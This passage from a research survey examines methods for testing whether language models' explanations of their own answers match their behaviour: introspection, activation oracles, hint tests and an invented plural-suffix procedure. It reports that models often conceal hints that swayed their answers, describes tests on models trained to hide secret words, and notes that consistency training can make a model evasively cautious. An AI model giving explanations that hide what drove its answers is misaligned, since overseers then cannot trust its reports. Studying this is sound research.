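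Singh and colleagues shuffled the moral labels before using them to define the groups. The new groups still depended on the activations but no longer on anything obvious in the sentences, and the model's accuracy fell almost to what it would get by always choosing the more common label. For groups defined without moral labels, a simple classifier given only the input, before any layer had processed it, matched or beat the model.

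Surface cues cannot explain the results of concept injection experiments, because the text contains no trace of the injected concept. Singh and colleagues accept that these experiments meet their first condition, but object that Claude may have detected only that something was unusual. They therefore added a test in which they steered the model through the prompt, with sentences such as "You are obsessed with X", and did not alter its activations directly.

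When the options were "injected thought" and "nothing", Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen3 32B reproduced Claude's pattern. They also reported injected thoughts after the steering prompts, which is not surprising, since they had no better option. A more informative test added "manipulated prompt" as a third option. Llama then did little better than chance and leaned towards "injection", while Qwen mostly chose "nothing".

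*Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic* (2026) found that two large open models could detect that something had been injected but could not identify it. Their guesses tended to be ordinary concrete objects, such as an apple. The paper compares this to the human reports studied by Nisbett and Wilson, in which people named a plausible cause instead of the real one.

These studies weaken the claim that a model knows what has happened to its activations, but it may still be able to detect an anomaly in them, which would give it information that a reader of the conversation lacks. Singh and colleagues could not test the Claude models, which may be better at telling the two kinds of manipulation apart, and they expect that training could teach a model to do this. The more important limit for rules is that an injected concept is a single idea, so detecting one doesn't show that a model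 could report a rule.

### Translating activations into text

Other researchers train a separate language model, called an activation oracle, to describe the activations. The oracle is typically a fine-tuned copy of the target. It receives some of the target's activations together with a question and answers in ordinary language. In one training task, the activations come from a conversation in which the target is told to act like a pirate, for example, and the oracle answers questions about how the target will behave. In another, the oracle reconstructs the text before or after the point where the activations were recorded.

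Anthropic tested the oracles on models with a known secret. One model had learned to hint at a word without saying it, and the oracle was given that model's activations and the question "What is the secret word?" On three of four tasks involving hidden knowledge or behaviour, oracles matched or beat the best earlier method.

The oracle is a separate model from the target, even if it began as a copy. Suppose the target has represented several facts about a user but has not inferred from them that the user is Irish. The oracle may infer this itself and report it as something the target had represented, or it may guess. *Learning Self-Interpretation from Interpretability Artifacts* reduces the difference between the two models by leaving the target's weights unchanged and training only a small adapter, with a few thousand parameters, that feeds activations back into the target. The target then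 describes its own activations more reliably, but the adapter is still trained on descriptions that came from elsewhere.

A natural language autoencoder needs no correct answers to questions about activations. As Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, explain, it consists of two models. One turns an activation h into a written description, and the other has to recover the activation from the description alone. Reinforcement learning rewards descriptions that make an accurate reconstruction ĥ possible. The quality of the reconstruction is

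score = 1 − (average of ‖h − ĥ‖²) / (average of ‖h − h̄‖²)

where h̄ is the average activation. A score of 0 is no better than always guessing the average, and 1 is perfect. The autoencoders reached 0.6 to 0.8, so their squared error was 20–40% of what that guess would produce.

A description can contain false statements and still produce a good reconstruction of the activation, because the right theme can help even if the details are wrong. For example, when a text mentioned a historical dynasty, a description might name a king who wasn't in the text. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore place more trust in claims that recur across neighbouring tokens, and check their conclusions in other ways.

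One check is to edit the description and see whether the target's behaviour changes to match. Claude Opus 4.6 had to complete a couplet whose first line ended in "grab it", and the description suggested that it was planning to end on "rabbit". The researchers changed the rabbit to a mouse throughout the description, changed related words to match, and turned both versions back into activations. When they added the difference to Claude's activations, the new line ended in "mouse" or "house" about half the time, though some of the lines were odd.

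The researchers could also look for evidence outside the model. An early version of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in Russian, and the descriptions suggested that it had taken the user for a native Russian speaker. This led them to faulty training data, in which someone had translated the prompts into English but left the responses in the original language. Karvonen and colleagues are less impressed by such successes, because they found that Opus could guess the causes in the published case studies from a description of the behaviour, without seeing any activations.

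They also tested whether activation oracles, natural language autoencoders or sparse autoencoders help Claude Opus 4.8 predict whether an edit to a prompt will change the behaviour of Qwen3 8B or Gemma 3 27B. Claude made its predictions either from the conversation alone or with one of these tools. None of the tools improved its predictions. The tools may do better on models with an implanted secret because the secret shows up as something that doesn't belong in the conversation. The cause of an ordinary behaviour is usually in the prompt, where Claude can already see it.

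The autoencoder's descriptions usually mentioned both the part of the prompt that mattered and the behaviour it affected. But they explicitly described one as causing the other for only 0.6% of the edits that changed the behaviour. The Jacobian lens has the same limitation, since it lists concepts without showing how they are related. Better tools might find the connection in the activations. Karvonen and colleagues also consider that it may not be there, in which case researchers would have to study the weights or trace the circuit to find it.

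## How should one test whether an explanation matches behaviour?

An explanation such as "the verb agrees with the head of the subject" implies answers to many new questions. To test whether the explanation matches behaviour, a researcher can work out those answers, put the questions to the model and count how often its answers match. The hard parts are choosing the questions and working out how high the count would have been without the explanation. The test doesn't need tools that read activations, which did little to help Claude predict how another model would behave.

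### Predicting the next answer

*Do Models Explain Themselves?* (Chen, Zhong and colleagues, 2023) gives an example in which GPT-4 answered "yes" when asked whether it is hard to get a BLT in Casablanca. It explained that Morocco is mostly Muslim, that people there rarely eat pork for religious reasons and that a BLT contains bacon. A reader would expect GPT-4 to also answer "yes" when asked whether it is hard to find pork belly in Casablanca, but it answered "no". The explanation was sensible and factually correct, but it misled the reader about the model's behaviour.

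Chen and colleagues call what they measure counterfactual simulatability, which is how well a reader of an explanation can infer the model's answers to related questions. Language models wrote ten such questions for each explanation of a yes-or-no answer. People then judged which answer, if any, the explanation implied. About 59% of the questions had an implied answer, and the researchers dropped the rest. They calculated two scores from those that remained:

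precision = share of these questions to which the model gives the implied answer

generality = 1 − average similarity between two of these questions

Generality matters because an explanation can be precise by implying very little. For example, "Muslims do not eat pork" covers a narrower range of questions than "humans do not eat meat". Precision and generality scores turned out to be unrelated, so a test should measure both.

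Precision on the yes-or-no questions was about 77% for GPT-3.5 and between 81% and 84% for GPT-4. Whether the model wrote its explanation before or after the answer made no clear difference. As a check on the method, the researchers made a model justify the answer it had not chosen, and precision fell from 83.4% to 38.2%. They also asked people to rate how convincing the explanations were. The ratings had almost no correlation with precision (about 0.02), although the raters agreed with each other fairly well (0.38). Training a model to give explanations that people like may therefore not make those explanations match its behaviour any better.

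The 80% figure is hard to interpret because Chen and colleagues didn't measure how well people could predict the answers without the explanation. Guessing would be right half the time, and a reader who assumes that GPT-4 usually gives the correct answer would do better. Mills, Su and colleagues (2023) describe an extreme case in *ALMANACS*. If a model is good at calculus, a calculus lesson will help a reader predict its answers to calculus questions, even though the lesson contains no information about the model.

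They therefore used questions without an objectively right answer, such as moral dilemmas and hiring decisions. GPT-4 had to predict a small model's answer to a new question after seeing ten similar questions and the model's answers to them. In one condition it also saw the reasons the model had given for those answers. The new questions contained details absent from the earlier ones, so finding the most similar earlier question was not enough. Seeing the reasons didn't reduce GPT-4's average error for either of the two models tested, and for one the error rose slightly.

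Explanations from newer models have done better on a different test. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* also compares predictions made with and without the explanation, then divides the improvement by the largest improvement possible:

normalised gain = (accuracy with − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

If readers predict 70% of the answers correctly without an explanation and 80% with one, the gain is 10 points out of a possible 30, or a third. Across 18 models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5, the gain ranged from 11% to 36.5%. The explanations raised accuracy by 4 to 11 percentage points. Five language models made the predictions, and some of them were also among the 18.

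Even when explanations improve predictions on average, some can be very bad. In 5% to 15% of cases, depending on the model, the explanation led all five predictors to the wrong answer. For example, GPT-5.2 had to choose whether a car should go straight and kill four men or swerve and kill four women. It chose to go straight, explaining that it avoids active measures when the numbers are equal. When the researchers swapped the men and the women, it chose to swerve, which killed the men again.

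Explanations seem to raise people's confidence more than their accuracy. Hong and Roth (2026), in *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, asked 28 people to predict GPT-4's answers to follow-up questions, first without and then with its explanation of an earlier answer. Their average confidence rose from 3.21 to 4.38 on a five-point scale, but their accuracy rose only from 61.4% to 63.4%. That is about 14 more correct predictions out of 700, which could be due to chance. Hong and Roth conclude that explanations help people predict the model's behaviour, but their study is much stronger evidence that explanations make people more confident. One participant reasoned that, because the explanation compared mail carriers with more dangerous jobs, the model would judge police officers to be in danger. Hong and Roth give this as an example of a persuasive detail that doesn't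 determine the model's answer.

### Choosing the new questions

Hong and Roth wrote follow-up questions in seven ways, and the choice had a large effect on how well people predicted the model's answers. Without an explanation, people correctly predicted 82% of the answers when the new question only changed a quantifier, as in "Do some birds fly?" instead of "Do all birds fly?" That leaves little room for an explanation to help. They predicted only 36%, worse than a coin flip, when the question changed an assumption, for example by asking about a visit to Berlin by a French president instead of a French king. Perhaps many expected the model to repeat its earlier answer.

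How much an explanation improves predictions also depends on the reader. When the readers were language models, explanations raised a weaker model's accuracy by about 30 percentage points and a stronger model's by about 15, because the stronger model already predicted well without them. A large gain may therefore mean that the explanation was good or that the reader predicted poorly without it.

*A Positive Case for Faithfulness* describes other ways to choose test questions badly. If a new question is too far from the original, it tests what the reader knows about the world. Suppose a model says that a hummingbird is heavier than a pea because the hummingbird weighs 2 grams and the pea 1 gram. A reader who wants to predict whether the model will say that a pea weighs the same as a dollar bill has to know how heavy the model thinks a dollar bill is. Random edits can produce cases that could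 never occur, such as a patient with a medically inconsistent history. Changing one detail at a time can miss a rule in which two details interact, such as one in which age matters only when cholesterol is high. To avoid these problems, the paper uses pairs of real cases that differ in at most two features.

### Edits and hints

A counterfactual test can also target one claim in an explanation. If the claim is that a patient's age decided the model's diagnosis, the researcher changes the age and checks whether the diagnosis changes. If the claim is that age played no part, the same edit should not change the diagnosis.

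The result can mislead in both directions. Herrewijnen and colleagues point out that a model may still label a review as positive or negative after someone removes every word that expresses a feeling, because it falls back on what it learned in training. The removed words may have influenced the original label all the same. An answer can also change because of something trivial, such as a missing comma, or because the edited text looks so odd that the model refuses to answer. A researcher can estimate the size of this second problem by adding control edits, which change about as much text but are irrelevant according to the explanation. If a new age changes 30% of the diagnoses and a new hospital name changes 28%, the researcher has learned almost nothing about the effect of age.

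In a hint test, the researcher gives the model a hint towards a wrong answer, such as a remark that a professor favours option B. If the model switches to B, the hint evidently influenced it, and a good explanation should mention it. Turpin, Michael and colleagues introduced hints of this kind in *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2023). *Measuring Faithfulness Depends on How You Measure* (Young, 2026) reports that they found models rarely mentioned a hint even when it had changed their answer. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Chen, Benton and colleagues tested models that reason before answering and reported that DeepSeek-R1 acknowledged the hint only 39% of the time.

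Young shows how much such a figure depends on who decides what counts as an acknowledgement. He gave 12 open models 498 questions with five kinds of hint, and the models switched to the hinted answer in 10,276 cases. He checked the chains of thought from these cases in three ways. A search for phrases such as "the professor suggested" found an acknowledgement in 74.4% of them. Adding a panel of three language models to check the cases the search missed raised this to 82.6%. Claude Sonnet 4, which had to judge whether the hint was a reason for the answer, found an acknowledgement in 69.7%.

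The difference was largest for sycophancy hints, which invite the model to defer to someone's opinion. The search and panel together found an acknowledgement in 97.3% of these cases and Claude in 53.9%. They agreed on 56.5% of the cases, but with such different rates they would have agreed on 53.7% by chance, so Cohen's kappa is only

(0.565 − 0.537) / (1 − 0.537) ≈ 0.06

In 883 cases, the search and panel accepted a chain of thought that Claude rejected, and the reverse happened twice. The two methods also ranked the 12 models differently, with Qwen3.5-27B first by one and seventh by the other.

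These methods differ because a model can mention a hint without admitting that it mattered. A model might write, "The professor suggests B, but let me work it out", and then settle on B for reasons it presents as its own. A text search would accept this explanation, but a strict judge would reject it. The strict judge is better for testing whether an explanation matches behaviour, because a reader of that chain of thought would wrongly expect the model to choose B even without the professor's remark.

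A model's failure to mention a hint is also open to interpretation. Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, argue that such tests confuse an unfaithful explanation with an incomplete one, because a short text can't describe everything that affected an answer. When they allowed models more computation, the models mentioned the hint more often, up to 90% of the time in some settings. They also found that an unmentioned hint can change the written reasoning and, through it, the answer. Nationality affected the loan model's answer in this way. It's fair to call such reasoning incomplete, but it leaves out the one factor that changed the answer, so a reader still can't predict what the model would do without that factor.

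Hint tests cover less than prediction tests. They examine only the cue that the researcher planted, and they produce no evidence when a model ignores it. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* predicts that models will ignore such cues more often as they improve. *Lie to Me* (2026) describes a different kind of edit, where researchers cut a chain of thought short, insert a mistake or paraphrase it. These edits show whether the answer depends on the written reasoning, which is some evidence about mechanism but doesn't reveal what happens inside the network.

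### Comparison with people's explanations

Some researchers compare a model's explanation with a person's. Brandl and Eberle (2024), in *Comparing zero-shot self-explanations with human rationales in multilingual text classification*, asked four open models whether a film review was positive or negative, then asked which words supported the answer. People had marked the supporting words in the same reviews. On English reviews, three of the models agreed moderately well with people (kappa 0.53 to 0.60), while the fourth reached only about 0.33.

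This comparison measures only plausibility. A model that has learned which words people usually cite will score well, regardless of what determined its answer. Brandl and Eberle tested faithfulness separately by masking the chosen words and measuring how far the probability of the model's answer fell. Masking the words people had chosen lowered the probability about as much as masking the words the model had chosen. So people who had never seen the model identified the words that affected its answer about as well as the model did.

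Agreement with one person can be a misleading measure even of plausibility. Herrewijnen and colleagues give the example of hate speech, where people with different backgrounds may label the same message differently and give different reasons. A model's label and reasons may therefore match one person's but not another's.

### A general score for a stated rule

Pres, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, give a general form that covers many of these tests. They define a consistency function, written φ, which takes several inputs together with the model's responses and returns a higher number the better the responses fit together. One of the responses can be a description of the others. If the model has stated a rule, and y₁ to y_K are its answers to the cases x₁ to x_K, the score is

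φ = Σ (1[the rule gives yᵢ for xᵢ] − 1), summed over the K cases

The term 1[…] equals 1 if the statement in the brackets is true and 0 if it is false. Each case therefore adds 0 if the rule gives the model's answer and −1 if it doesn't, so a perfect score is 0. The example given is a model that predicts the positions of planets and should also be able to state the law behind its predictions.

The formula contains the model's rule and answers but not the correct answers. Pres and colleagues want to train models to score well on functions like this, but they warn that rewarding consistency alone has trivial solutions. For example, a model could learn to be so cautious that it never says anything it might contradict. They would therefore combine the score with an ordinary training objective that rewards correct or helpful answers.

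Testing doesn't push a model towards trivial solutions as training does, but a trivial solution can still get a perfect score. A model that adds "-ka" to every noun, and gives that as its rule, gets a perfect score of 0 however the language really works. The score correctly shows that the explanation matches the behaviour, but the researcher has to check separately whether the explanation is correct about the language.

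Pres and colleagues also require that an explanation be simpler than the system it explains. Without this condition, a model could "explain" its answers to 40 questions by listing them, which would again score 0. Mills and colleagues mention the extreme case of a copy of the model's weights, which predicts every answer but does not improve the reader's understanding. In practice, a researcher can limit the length of the explanation and test it on cases chosen after the model has written it, for which a list of old cases would be useless.

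### One suffix, two rules

The following test is invented. A researcher makes up a language with two plural suffixes, "-ka" and "-mi", and gives a model twelve nouns with their meanings and plurals. Among them are pelo (goat), with the plural "peloka", and dorat (stone), with the plural "doratmi". All the nouns for people and animals in the list end in a vowel, and all the nouns for things end in a consonant. Two rules therefore fit the examples equally well:

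- **Ending:** nouns that end in a vowel take "-ka", and nouns that end in a consonant take "-mi".
- **Animacy:** nouns for people and animals take "-ka", and nouns for things take "-mi".

The researcher then prepares 40 new nouns, ten of each of these kinds:

| Example | Ending rule | Animacy rule | Does it separate the rules? |
|---|---|---|---|
| rami (fish) | -ka | -ka | No |
| tolun (rope) | -mi | -mi | No |
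| besa (cup) | -ka | -mi | Yes |
| gorid (horse) | -mi | -ka | Yes |

When asked for the rule, the model states the ending rule. In separate sessions, it forms the plurals of the 40 nouns. It gives the expected suffix for all 20 nouns on which the rules agree and follows the ending rule for 18 of the 20 on which they differ.

| Rule | Matches among all 40 nouns | Matches among the 20 that separate the rules |
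|---|---|---|
| Ending | 38 (95%) | 18 (90%) |
| Animacy | 22 (55%) | 2 (10%) |

If the researcher had used only nouns like "rami" and "tolun", both rules would have scored 100%, and a model that stated the wrong one would have passed. Adding such nouns to the others raises the animacy rule's score from 10% to 55%. The researcher should therefore calculate a separate score for the 20 nouns for which the rules predict different answers.

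Raw agreement on those nouns is 90%, but guessing would be right half the time, and so would always choosing "-ka". The corrected score is

(0.90 − 0.50) / (1 − 0.50) = 0.80

This is the normalised gain again, with a guesser in place of the reader who has no explanation. The animacy rule's corrected score is −0.80 because the model nearly always does the opposite of what the rule predicts. On the scale used by Pres and colleagues, the ending rule scores −2 and the animacy rule scores −18.

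Someone who guessed all 20 suffixes would match the ending rule at least 18 times in about one in 5,000 attempts, so the match is very unlikely to be luck. But with only 20 nouns, the observed 90% is compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 70% to 97%, or a corrected score between 0.4 and 0.94.

The researcher should also look at the two exceptions. Perhaps both are nouns for people, such as "teacher", and the model treats people differently from animals. To find out, the researcher needs to test the model on new nouns for people that end in a consonant. Adding an exception to the rule and scoring the revised rule on the same 20 nouns would prove little, because a rule can always be changed to fit cases already seen.

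The score of 0.80 measures only how well the model's explanation matches its behaviour. Both rules fit the twelve examples, so if the researcher designed the language around animacy, the model has described its own plurals fairly well but the language wrongly. It is also unknown how the model chooses a plural. It may check whether the last letter is a vowel, or it may copy the suffix of the example spelled most like the new noun, and these two methods could produce nearly the same plurals.

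Suppose a second model reads the same twelve examples and has to say how the first model forms plurals, without seeing any of its answers. It also states the ending rule, so its explanation matches the same 18 nouns and scores 0.80. The first model's explanation is just as accurate as it was, and a user can rely on it to predict new plurals. But it is no longer evidence that the first model has special knowledge of itself, because both models may have inferred the more obvious rule from the examples. If the second model had stated the animacy rule instead, the first would have had an advantage, but the researcher would still need to rule out that any sufficiently similar model would have had the same advantage.

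### A procedure

The table turns this example into a general procedure and shows which of the three questions each step helps to answer.

| Step | Question |
|---|---|
| 1. Choose an unfamiliar rule, and list the rival rules that fit the same examples | Correctness and behaviour match |
| 2. Check the stated rule against the language or physical system | Correctness |
| 3. Ask for the explanation and for the answers in separate sessions | Behaviour match |
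| 4. Test cases that separate the rivals, and cases at the rule's boundary | Behaviour match, and correctness where the right answer is known |
| 5. Ask each question several times | Behaviour match |
| 6. Reword the prompts | Behaviour match |
| 7. Compare the score with predictions made without the explanation | Behaviour match |
| 8. Have people check any model that acts as a judge | Whichever question the judge is marking |

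Using an invented rule, like those in the phonology problems, keeps the model from repeating a textbook explanation. Researchers should write down the rival rules before seeing any answers. Otherwise they may be tempted to choose test cases that favour the rule the model has stated.

The explanation and the answers should come from separate sessions. If a model explains the rule and then applies it in the same conversation, it may follow the rule because it has just written it, since reading a rule changes how models judge sentences. If it answers first, it can explain the rule by summarising its answers, as any reader could. Herrewijnen and colleagues also note that asking for an explanation can change a model's accuracy. The suffix test therefore needs 41 sessions, one for the explanation and one for each of the 40 nouns, all starting with the same twelve examples.

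It is also useful to run a session in which the model receives its own stated rule without the examples, as in the staged sessions of the physics tests. This tests whether the model can apply the rule as stated, which is part of explanatory competence. If it gets all 40 plurals right, its two departures from the rule in the main test probably didn't come from trouble applying it.

**Boundary cases.** A rule about vowels is unclear for a noun that ends in "y", and a rule about animacy is unclear for a robot or a corpse. In the explanation session, the researcher should ask the model how its rule applies to such cases, then test them. Cases that the rule doesn't cover, according to the model's answer, should not count as errors. Chen and colleagues also left out questions to which an explanation implied no answer. But the researcher should report the share of cases left out, because a rule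 that covers only half the nouns is less useful than one that covers nearly all.

**Repeated samples.** Chat software usually draws tokens at random, so a model may write "besaka" in one session and "besami" in the next. Suppose the researcher asks for each of the 20 separating plurals ten times. The model follows the ending rule every time for 14 nouns, seven times for four nouns and once for two nouns. Overall, it follows the rule in 85% of its answers. Someone who knew its most frequent answer for every noun would predict

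(14 × 1 + 4 × 0.7 + 2 × 0.9) / 20 = 93%

No explanation that gives one suffix per noun could do better than this. Of the 15 points that the ending rule misses, 7 are therefore due to randomness and 8 to a fault in the rule. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* made the same calculation for Qwen3-32B. The model's explanations achieved a normalised gain of 35.6%, while the randomness of its answers limited the possible gain to 77.8%, so most of the shortfall had another cause. Repeating the questions doesn't add new cases, however, so two hundred answers about 20 nouns still show only how the model treats those 20 nouns.

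**Reworded prompts.** The researcher should change the instructions, the layout and the order of the examples while keeping the nouns the same. If the ending rule fits 18 nouns with one wording and 11 with another, the explanation describes the model's behaviour only under some wordings. The researcher should also reword the request for an explanation. If seven sessions produce the ending rule and three produce the animacy rule, reporting only the rule that fits better would exaggerate how well the model's explanations match its behaviour. It is better to score every explanation and report the average.

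**Predictions without the explanation.** In the suffix test, guessing gives a baseline of 50%. For most real questions, the baseline must come from readers who see the same examples and answers but not the explanation. These readers should know as much as the people who will use the explanation, since less knowledgeable readers make any explanation look more helpful than it is. One can also compare the explanation with a second model's, but this tests self-knowledge and doesn't answer any of the three questions.

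**Human checks on judges.** Software can compare suffixes exactly, but someone has to turn a loosely worded explanation into predictions. For example, "the plural depends on how the word finishes" leaves open which suffix goes with which ending. Researchers often give this job to a language model, and the evidence on how well models do it is mixed. Chen and colleagues found that GPT-4 agreed with people about as well as people agreed with each other, with kappas of 0.49 and 0.50. Hong and Roth, drawing on the same collection of questions, found that a model's predictions matched people's only about 60% of the time, while guessing would match 50%.

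At least two people should therefore do the same prediction task for a random sample of the explanations, without seeing the judge's verdicts or the tested model's answers. The sample must include cases on which several judges agree, because judges can share a mistake. The tested model shouldn't be the only judge of its own explanations, since a model that consistently misinterprets a rule will mark its own errors as correct. Young recommends publishing the range of results from different judges, along with the exact instructions they received.

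None of the eight steps tests mechanism match. To test it, a researcher would have to find the activations that represent the last letter of "besa", replace them with those from a noun that ends in a consonant, and see whether the model switches from "-ka" to "-mi". If it did, and a similar swap between the activations that represent a cup and a horse had no effect, the ending rule would describe part of the model's computation as well as the plurals it produces.
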